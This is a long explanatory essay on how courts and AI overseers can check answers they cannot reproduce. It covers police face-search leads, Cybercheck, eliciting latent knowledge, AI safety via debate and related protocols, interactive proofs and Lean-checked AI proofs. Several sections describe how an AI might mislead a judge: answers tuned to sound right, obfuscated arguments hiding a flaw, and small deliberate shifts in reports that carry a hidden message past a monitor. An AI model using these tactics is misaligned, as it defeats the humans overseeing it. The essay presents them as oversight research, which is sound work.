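Part of the dispute about what evidence remains without the match concerns the building's front entrance, which police had watched the man from the shop go in and out of. The State now says this entrance leads only to Tolbert's apartment, and a police report from the time says it opens directly into the apartment. The warrant application didn't mention this, so the ACLU argues that it connected the man only to a building with several apartments. An honest account of the face search and one more sentence about the entrance might well have justified the warrant. If the final ruling goes against the State, prosecutors will have lost strong evidence because of how the detective described the lead, even if the lead was correct.

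### Hiding where a lead came from

In parallel construction, investigators learn something from a source they want to keep secret, then find a second route to the same evidence and present only that route in court. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from intercepts and informants, and that agents had instructions to hide where the tips came from. Local police might be told to look out for a particular truck, find a traffic violation to justify stopping it, and search it for drugs. They would then report that the case began with the traffic stop.

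The drugs in the truck are real, and a laboratory can test them. Agencies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since revealing a source could get an informant killed. But a defendant who doesn't know about the tip cannot ask whether the police obtained it legally. A judge can examine a sensitive source in private and decide how much to tell the defence, but only if the police admit to the judge that the source exists.

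Some secrecy about face searches has the same effect, even if nobody invents a false story. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The disclaimer in Tolbert's case may have encouraged this secrecy. It told investigators to verify the match, but also not to share the report outside their agency or use the results in "any court filing". An officer could reasonably wonder how to obey that and still tell a judge why he suspected Tolbert. Agencies should drop the second instruction, because the judge needs to know that the lead is weak.

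### Cybercheck and leads that nobody can reproduce

Disclosure helps only if information about how the tool reached its conclusions is available. Cybercheck, made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, was supposed to use machine learning and public internet data to show that a person was at a particular place and time. American police used its reports in serious cases, including murders, and some prosecutors tried to use them at trial. Defence lawyers who asked how the program had reached its conclusions could not get enough information to reproduce them. NBC News reported in 2024 that a New York judge had barred its findings because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge had blocked another analysis after the company's founder refused to disclose the method.

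An unexplained lead from an AI tool can mislead detectives well before trial. They can follow it up and see whether it is right, but they may also count the lead itself as confirmation. Suppose a detective already suspects Harker, enters his name in such a tool and gets a report that his phone was near the warehouse. She now appears to have two reasons to suspect him. But if the tool would have produced the same report for any name she entered, the report gives her no additional reason to suspect him.

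She could test this by entering the names of people she knows were elsewhere that night, including some who were abroad. If the tool places them at the warehouse too, its report about Harker is worthless. Harker's defence can't run that test later if the company doesn't keep the data behind its reports or let outsiders use the tool.

A police department could also build a track record by logging every lead and its outcome, including the many that led nowhere. It would need to be strict about what counts as a success, since any arrest that police made because of a match would look like one. Lipps's arrest would have looked like a success for nearly six months.

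## True answers whose supporting arguments are too long to check

People who supervise an AI system may never find out whether its answers were right. Suppose a city asks an AI model whether an old bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries for another thirty years. The model works through far more inspection records and stress calculations than the city's engineer could, and it answers yes. The engineer is the judge, but she can't redo the work or wait thirty years to see whether the answer was true.

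### What a model may know but training cannot reward

Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well, so someone must be able to score those answers. Information is accessible if the developers can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict tomorrow's traffic may also predict next month's. All other information is inaccessible. Developers can check a prediction of what a colleague will say next, but not a claim about what she is thinking. A model might well represent her thoughts to predict her words, but rewarding it for correct predictions would not teach it to describe those thoughts.

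Fingerprint examiners can't fully explain their judgements, but somebody can test them on known prints and count their mistakes. Nobody can test an AI this way on questions about inaccessible information, because there are no known answers to compare its answers with.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that looks for actions with good predicted results. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. On the bridge, one plan might strengthen a cracked beam and another might move the strain gauge from the beam to sound steel, and both would produce reassuring readings. To predict the readings well, the model may have to track where the gauge is, and the engineer would like to ask it where that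 is.

An engineer could train the model to answer questions using cases where she knows what happened, but two different methods would answer all of them correctly. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls them direct translation, which puts the model's own picture of events into human terms, and the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. Their answers differ only when the observations would mislead a person, for example because somebody has moved a gauge. The engineer therefore can't tell from a perfect training record which method the model has learned.

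The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward answers that vary more with the model's internal state, since a human simulator responds only to what people can observe. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The system could use the internal state as a source of randomness for choosing among stories that a person would find consistent with the observations. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

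### Why convincing answers win

Suppose the engineer scores answers about 1,000 bridges, none of which she can test. True answers convince her 90% of the time, because the truth sometimes sounds odd. Answers chosen to sound right convince her 97% of the time. Training will therefore favour answers chosen to sound right, and the average score she gives will go up. Barnes and Christiano argued in *Debate update* (2020) that any system of rewards is likely to have this problem when nobody has the correct answers to score against.

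More careful scoring would help only with mistakes the engineer can notice. Debate uses a second model to try to point out the ones the engineer misses.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
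4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate ends when one side has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

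The full argument for a holiday in Bali would include every point about beaches, prices and weather, with every reply to each. The judge of a debate sees only one line of that argument. If both debaters are strong and each picks its best reply, that line is evidence about the lines they did not pursue, just as one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

An opponent who points out errors can save a judge a lot of checking. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but she can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they disagree about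 a single number, and the judge tests it.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, since real judges are people and debaters don't play perfectly. For natural language they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say people will have to test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a lying debater can win by being more convincing, and proposes that the models narrow their disagreement as they would with a mediator.

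### Cross-examining a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. For example, a debater might say that a bridge is "in good condition". If the opponent criticizes the road surface, the debater claims to have meant the structure, and vice versa.

Their remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes the statement, and Bob can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning would help Alice. Alice must either settle the details in advance, which gives Bob something definite to attack, or risk a contradiction that he can show to the judge. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer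 instead. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say in *Writeup* that a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the idea of cross-examination.

In theory, cross-examination lets the judge settle even harder problems, including some whose proofs are exponentially long. But this result and the PSPACE one both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example of the primes, Bob could point to the wrong half because he knew how many primes each half contained. With limited computing power, Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing where her argument goes wrong.

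### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often construct one. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and Alice has to argue that it is safe. She picks a statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the east bearings carry more weight than the west bearings", and makes two claims:

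- The east bearings carry more weight.
- If the east bearings carry more weight, the bridge is safe.

Together these claims imply that the bridge is safe. It is unsafe, so they can't both be true. If the statement about the bearings is false, the first claim is wrong. If it is true, the second is wrong. (As in formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) Bob doesn't know which bearings carry more, so he can't say which claim to attack. Alice can then split each claim in the same way. After seven rounds of splitting she has 128 claims, each of which looks about 99% likely to be true. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which.

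Factoring gives a starker example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If Alice says the number has no factor below some point and none above it, Bob knows that one of these claims is wrong, but he might have to solve a problem too hard for any known computer program to say which. Barnes and Christiano thought this trick would not fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. Their physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied, with steps that looked like an honest debater's.

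### A hundred steps and one mistake

Suppose Alice's case for the bridge has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and one is false. Each step looks 99% likely to be right. Bob is honest and tells the engineer that there is a mistake, but he can't say where. If she checks one step at random, there is a 99% chance that it will be right.

Now suppose the bridge is safe and all 100 steps are right. Bob is dishonest this time, and tells her that there is a mistake but that he can't say where. She checks a step and it is right.

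The judge has learned almost nothing from finding one step correct. She was certain to find it correct if the argument is sound and 99% likely to if it is flawed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. Even if she checks 50 steps and finds them all correct, the ratio is only 2. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such debates if half the arguments were sound and she always recognised a false step when she checked it.

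| What the judge does | False conclusions she accepts | True conclusions she rejects | Steps she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one random step and accepts if it is right | 495 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks up to 50 random steps | 250 | 0 | up to 50,000 |
| Checks up to all 100 steps | 0 | 0 | up to 100,000 |
| Rejects any argument that might hide a mistake | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The first policy would get worse during training. A debater that uses obfuscated arguments for false conclusions would still win 99% of the time, so training would do little to discourage them, and the share of flawed arguments could rise well above half. The last policy is safe but discards every true answer that needs a long argument. Checking every step works when there are 100, but if there were ten million, the engineer still couldn't tell whether the argument was sound.

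Obfuscated arguments are hard to tell from honest ones because both can be long and fail if any step fails. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to side with the honest debater. An experienced engineer might sense that Alice has approached the problem in a suspiciously messy way, but if that feeling comes from having seen many other bridges, Bob can't turn it into steps for the judge to check. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are entitled to be 90% confident in far more answers than they could justify to a layperson step by step.

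They conclude that a judge can trust an argument that passes random checks if those checks would probably have found a flaw had the conclusion been false. That could be because the argument is short, or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could follow, even though the judge checks only a small part of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. For a large computer program, writing out the whole argument would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. A model that reached its answer by some shortcut might be unable to do this.

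### Letting the opponent be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper first released in 2025, give the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims that support it.
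3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for the human judge to decide.

At the end, Alice's reward is the size of Bob's error if she chose the right direction, and she loses the same amount if she chose the wrong one:

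reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she says Bob's estimate is about right, her reward is zero. In earlier rounds, she earns rewards by predicting the direction of any inconsistency between Bob's probability for a claim and the probabilities he then gives for its parts.

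Take the flawed argument for the bridge, simplified to one round. Bob says that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, but that exactly one is wrong, so the chance that the bridge is safe is zero. These estimates are consistent. Alice has to show that one of them is off. If she picks a step at random and says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99% of cases where the step is right, and loses 0.99 in the other 1%:

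0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The trick worked before because Bob had to point to the mistake. Now Alice would have to know where it is to average more than zero, and she has built the argument so that she doesn't know. She also gets a reward at the start that depends on whether Bob's estimate for the whole claim supports her answer. Bob's estimate is zero, so she would do better to admit that the bridge is unsafe.

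Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her rewards down in this way without needing much more computation than she does. But the proof builds Bob's estimates by correcting every error that Alice could exploit, which requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims he must assess at once, so in practice Alice would have to split her 100 steps into small groups over several rounds.

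### Why a true claim can still lose

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and Bob is the dishonest one. He again estimates that each step is 99% likely to be right and that the whole claim is certainly false. Alice knows that every step is right, so she picks one, says "too low" and gains 0.01 points. Bob loses only 0.01 points for denying a true conclusion.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors are arranged. In a chain of 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, because the errors could be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong. Such a chain therefore has a ρ of 100.

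Suppose Alice instead argues that a type of steel resists cracking because a majority of published studies, 66 of 99, found that it does. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob would have to say that the 66 studies have, on average, at least a 26% chance of being wrong. If Alice is honest, she could pick a study that he rated at least 26% likely to be wrong and gain at least 0.26. Here ρ is about 4.

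The number of training debates needed to see a useful difference between honest and dishonest play grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, this is 64 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100. Developers therefore have to set a limit on ρ, and Alice will usually lose with an argument that exceeds it, even if every step is true and both debaters know it. The protocol can't accept her argument without also accepting obfuscated ones that look the same. But she needs only one stable argument, and training should push her to look for it. In a debate about a computer program, for example, she could provide overlapping tests so that her case doesn't depend on any single one.

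Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect empirical science and legal arguments to be stable because these combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That is only partly true of a criminal trial. Phone records and a bank card might still place Tom Harker at the warehouse if one witness were discredited. But the prosecution must prove every element of arson, including intent, and the case fails if any one is unproven. Mathematical proofs are less stable still, since a single false step can invalidate them. For mathematics, they suggest having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check.

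The paper's history illustrates the difficulty. The way an early version defined stability introduced an error into its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now among the paper's authors.

### Losing for being too sensitive

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues). Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims to debate further. He picks at random, with higher probabilities for claims that matter more to the conclusion.

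A score measures the sensitivity. If the conclusion is false, Bob's chance of landing on a false claim is at least one divided by the score:

| Alice's argument | Score | Bob's chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are right | 100 | at least 1% |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | at least 2% |
| 66 of 99 studies agree | just under 4 | at least 26% |

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a false conclusion has at least a 1 in 64 chance of leading the judge to a false claim. By the rule of three, about 190 debates on the same question would catch the false conclusion 95% of the time. Checking every claim could mean judging nearly a million of them (99 × 99 × 99).

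In the new protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims are false, only how her argument is structured. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. But both protocols accept the same class of arguments, so a debater defending a true claim still loses under the new one if the claim has no stable argument.

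Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol working on the same terms needs a number of human judgements that grows in the same way with the score and the number of rounds, so none can do much better. The proof assumes that each of the final small claims is a separate question, and that the protocol can ask for the judge's verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how she reaches them. Interactive proofs about computer programs avoid a similar limit by using the structure of the calculation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could treat human judgement that way.

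### A judge who makes mistakes

These guarantees also assume that the judge is right about the small claims that reach her. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when she is sometimes wrong. It also drops the assumption that the debaters know how she decides. Instead, the debaters have to learn this from her verdicts, one question at a time, and never see the correct answers.

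In many ordinary learning problems, a learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of errors in its feedback. Lechner and colleagues show that debate can do much worse. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem that the debaters could learn with at most d mistakes if the judge were perfect. If she gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes they must make grows in proportion to d × k. This is a worst case, and nobody knows how close real debates come to it. But it means that even if a judge is right 99% of the time, the debaters may be right much less often.

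They also found problems that two competing debaters can never learn but that two cooperating debaters could learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In the cooperative version, Bob still raises objections, but only to help the judge reach the right answer.

### When the verdict is right and the debate still misleads

A judge who reaches the right verdict may also form beliefs about things she never meant to examine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater can prove that it is, using evidence chosen to also hint that somebody neglected its maintenance. The city then correctly closes the bridge but may blame the wrong contractor.

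In the 2023 protocol, Alice reports a long series of probabilities, and Bob may challenge any that is too far from the truth. The rules have to allow a small margin of error because both debaters work from samples. Alice can use this margin to send a hidden message by shifting every report slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning hardly changes. Over many rounds, the shifts reveal the message to anyone who knows the code. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until the whole message has been revealed. If Alice halves the shift, she may therefore need about four times as many rounds. The analysis assumes that the true probabilities stay between 1% and 99% and that the hidden message is uncertain beforehand.

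Alice arguably isn't being honest here, because she reports numbers that she knows are slightly off. The paper also has an example without that problem. A program must find any one of several marked items in a long list. It tends to pick from the first half of the list when the hidden answer is "no" and from the second half when it is "yes". Every item it returns is correct, but its choice still signals the hidden answer.

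Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also challenge a persistent drift across many reports. Random errors tend to cancel out but a deliberate shift doesn't, so checking 100 reports together can reveal a shift about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single report. This makes more work for the judge, and it wouldn't catch an Alice who reported every number accurately but chose which true things to mention.

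## Verifying an answer without understanding how it was reached

In a debate, the judge follows only part of a long argument, but she can check some claims without following any of it. Suppose an AI model says that 4,294,967,297 is not a prime number because it equals 641 × 6,700,417. The judge multiplies the two numbers on paper and gets 4,294,967,297. She then knows the claim is true, though she doesn't know how the model found 641. It may have tried one divisor after another, used a theorem she has never heard of, or repeated the factorization from a textbook.

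*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calls this verifiability without transparency. The judge tests the claim's consequences, or the support offered for it, without looking inside the model or reconstructing how it reached the answer. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning may be false, but that doesn't affect the check, since the judge can confirm that 641 divides the number regardless of who suggested it.

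### Random questions

Most claims have no proof as short as a pair of factors. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering questions that the verifier picks at random.

Suppose the makers of the gait program claim that it can tell a pair of identical twins apart by their walk, although no person can. To check the claim, the judge tosses a coin where the makers can't see it, films one twin or the other depending on how it lands, and asks the program which twin the film shows. If the program can't tell them apart, it has a 50% chance of being right. She then tosses again and makes a new film.

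If a false claim passes each round with probability at most q, and the rounds are independent, it passes all k rounds with probability at most qᵏ. Here q is 1/2, so a program that guesses passes five rounds 1 time in 32, ten rounds 1 time in 1,024, and twenty rounds about 1 time in a million.

Under the rule of three, it took 3 million clean tests to support an error rate of one in a million, because a validation study looks for rare errors. Detecting guessing takes far fewer tests, because a program that is guessing is wrong half the time. Twenty right answers in twenty rounds are strong evidence that the program isn't guessing, but it could still be wrong about one film in a hundred. A program that is right 99% of the time has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in twenty rounds, so a judge who rejects the claim at the first mistake will sometimes reject a true one.

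The guarantee depends on the makers not knowing how the coin landed. If the judge alternated the twins, somebody could give the right answers without watching the films. She must also make sure the films differ only in the walk. If one twin always wears white shoes, the program can pass every round using only the shoes. The makers will then have proved that it can tell the films apart, which is less than they claimed.

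### Proofs that a computer checks

Verification without understanding works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel can therefore catch a single bad step in a ten-million-step argument, which a human judge would miss.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method of solution. The theorem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.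 In larger grids both formulas have an enormous number of terms. There is a short cut for the determinant, but the theorem rules out a comparable one for the permanent. In the posts around Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that for an n × n grid, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of additions and multiplications that grows roughly as

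2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and that the Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. No human mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic posted them. That would be a good reason to withhold judgement on an ordinary paper of that length, but it matters much less for a Lean proof because the kernel has checked every step. OpenAI's proof is further support. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the two proofs as similar in some ideas but different at some key points.

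In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results by an internal model. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, notes that only some had a Lean certificate. One result, on the Hodge conjecture, was retracted because of a sign error. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

### What people still have to confirm

Lean's kernel checks that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a bank asks a model to prove that no customer's balance can fall below zero, where the balance is deposits minus withdrawals. If the model declares all these amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof at once. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so the balance in the proof can't be negative however much the customer withdraws. The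 proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether a real customer's balance could fall below zero.

A less extreme case involves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved it, with proofs in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company had announced, so the kernel's guarantee applies only to the weaker theorem. Anthropic's paper disclosed that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. These models were further copies of the ones that wrote the Lean proof, and a copy may well repeat the original's misunderstanding of a definition.

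People can confirm what a Lean proof establishes with far less reading than the proof itself would need. They have to read the final statement and every definition it relies on, and check Lean's list of the assumptions the proof used, in case somebody added one or left a step unproved. In one of Computational Complexity's semi-fictional dialogues, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and a character admits to not having read it. The hypothesis fits in a sentence, although the definitions behind it take more space.

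The same division applies to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In principle, a DNA company could use this method to prove that its program carries out its published equations. That would be better evidence than three days of reading the code. It would largely settle the dispute over whether programmers had mistyped a formula, but it would not show that the equations describe real DNA mixtures.

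### Why mathematicians still want explanations

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now require authors to show that they understand their work. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one human author must appear in the video and give the talk. The authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but the talk should reflect their own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

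The video doesn't test whether the theorem is true. It may not supply a proof missing from the paper, and someone can give an excellent talk about a false theorem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives other reasons for the video: AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and a conference is also where people meet to learn from each other. A speaker who can't answer basic questions is not much use there, even if the theorem is correct. The committee also wanted to limit the number of papers, and set a maximum of five per author. The public list still reached 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

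Specialists already treat correctness and understanding separately. Henry Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, and OpenAI later proved a stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct because there is supposed to be a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. After OpenAI proved it, she spent weeks working out how the proof went, then gave talks explaining it to colleagues.

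People who read a proof mostly gain the ability to do something further with it. In the Computational Complexity dialogue, Lance says that people mainly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems, but then suggests that they could ask ChatGPT to adapt the old proof instead. Even if he is right, somebody has to know the subject well enough to check whether a formal statement matches what its authors intended, which requires understanding the theorem but not its proof.

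Courts and AI supervisors often want an explanation to help them judge whether an answer is right. Nobody can formally prove that the gait program's identification is right, so an explanation could help there. But once Lean has checked a theorem's proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim, an explanation adds almost nothing to the case for believing the theorem.

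### When the verifier is a person

Unlike the kernel, a human judge may get tired or misread a line. Zhang and colleagues work out what a judge who sometimes makes mistakes can still guarantee when she questions a language model. In their example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that the schedule has no clashes. Before the conversation, she lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

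The guarantee against accepting a false claim has these conditions:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and stays fixed during the review.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.
- The judge carries out each check correctly with at least some known probability, even if the model tries to confuse her.

Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the judge performs it correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes the round is then at most

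1 − c × (1 − q)

If q is 1/2 and c is 0.9, this is 0.55. A judge who will accept a 5% risk of being fooled needs six passed checks, because 0.55⁶ is about 2.8%. A judge who never made mistakes would need five. The calculation still holds if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. The judge can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as she keeps a fixed chance of asking a random question in each round. Requests for clarification don't count as evidence.

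More checks make a true claim less likely to pass, because the judge might wrongly fail it in any round. With these figures, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing all six rounds, even if the model always answers well. If the model sometimes cites the wrong record, the chance is lower.

As with the 100-step argument for the bridge, random checks are a poor way to find a single mistake. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly would need the schedule to pass more than 300 random checks to get the risk of missing the mistake below 5%. If she instead went through the whole list twice, she would make only 200 checks and, on the same assumption, miss the mistake at most 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when any false claim must fail a large share of them.

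Checking the multiplication of two large grids of numbers is a good example. Instead of redoing the whole calculation, the judge picks some columns of the answer at random, adds them up, and compares the total with one she gets from the original grids by a short calculation. If the answer is wrong anywhere, at least half of the possible choices of columns will expose it. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one full multiplication by a person who has the same total time:

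| Method | False answers accepted, at most | True answers accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random checks meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But the paper assumes, rather than measures, how reliable people are at each task. Full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as mentally demanding as assumed.

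Nobody has tested the method on people. In simulations, one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks or the formal rule for accepting an answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers unchanged, and 67% of its true ones. On a harder test, it accepted 32% of the false answers and only 25% of the true ones. Questioning a prover therefore guarantees nothing unless the questions have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

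### Checking a claim while its grounds stay hidden

In the test with the twins, the judge tosses the coin, so she knows each correct answer before the program gives it and could have written out the whole conversation herself. If she follows the rules, she learns only that the program can tell the twins apart. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

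Cryptographers have general methods for building such proofs when an ordinary computation can check the claim. For example, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model in advance, then proves that a response came from it. A company with a secret DNA program could similarly commit to one version of the code and prove that it calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion from the laboratory's data. The company could also, in principle, prove that the hidden code matches the published equations. New York's FST sometimes dropped a locus that its published method kept, so its developers could not have proved this.

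Verification becomes difficult when checking the claim requires something outside the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug. A company says its secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests, and a possible partner wants to check this without learning the molecule's structure. But the partner needs a sample for the laboratory to test, and a sample reveals the structure.

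They prove that no protocol can solve this problem in general, even if the partner has as much time as the original computation took. A simplified version of the argument compares two situations:

1. No molecule passes all the tests. A dishonest company picks one at random, invents perfect results for it, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest company would.
2. That molecule really does pass all the tests, and the company is honest.

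In both cases, the company sends the same messages and the laboratory would give the same results for every molecule except this one. A partner who never has this molecule tested therefore makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one. To tell the cases apart, the partner must have the molecule tested, and so must learn what it is. The theorem rules out a method that works for every claim of this kind, but it treats test results as independent random bits, so a private check may still be possible for some real drugs.

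Debate doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the debater defending the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge could pool what they have learned, but together they are in the same position as the partner, and the same proof applies.

Chiesa and colleagues offer a solution based on digital signatures. The laboratory tests the molecule for the company and signs each result with a signature that nobody else can forge. The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds signed results supporting its claim. The partner learns neither the structure nor the individual results. This needs no honest opponent. Unlike in the recent debate protocols, the argument also doesn't have to survive small errors. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everybody has to trust it to sign only genuine results.

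A trade secret can stay hidden while others check a claim about it if the parties can state the claim precisely and either compute the answer or trust somebody to sign the outside facts it depends on. For a DNA program, an independent body could sign a set of test mixtures and their true contributors. The company could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show how often its secret code had been right on them. The proof would cover only the claim the parties had written down, whereas a defence expert reading the code under a protective order might notice a fault that nobody had thought to ask about.

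### Claims that nobody can state formally

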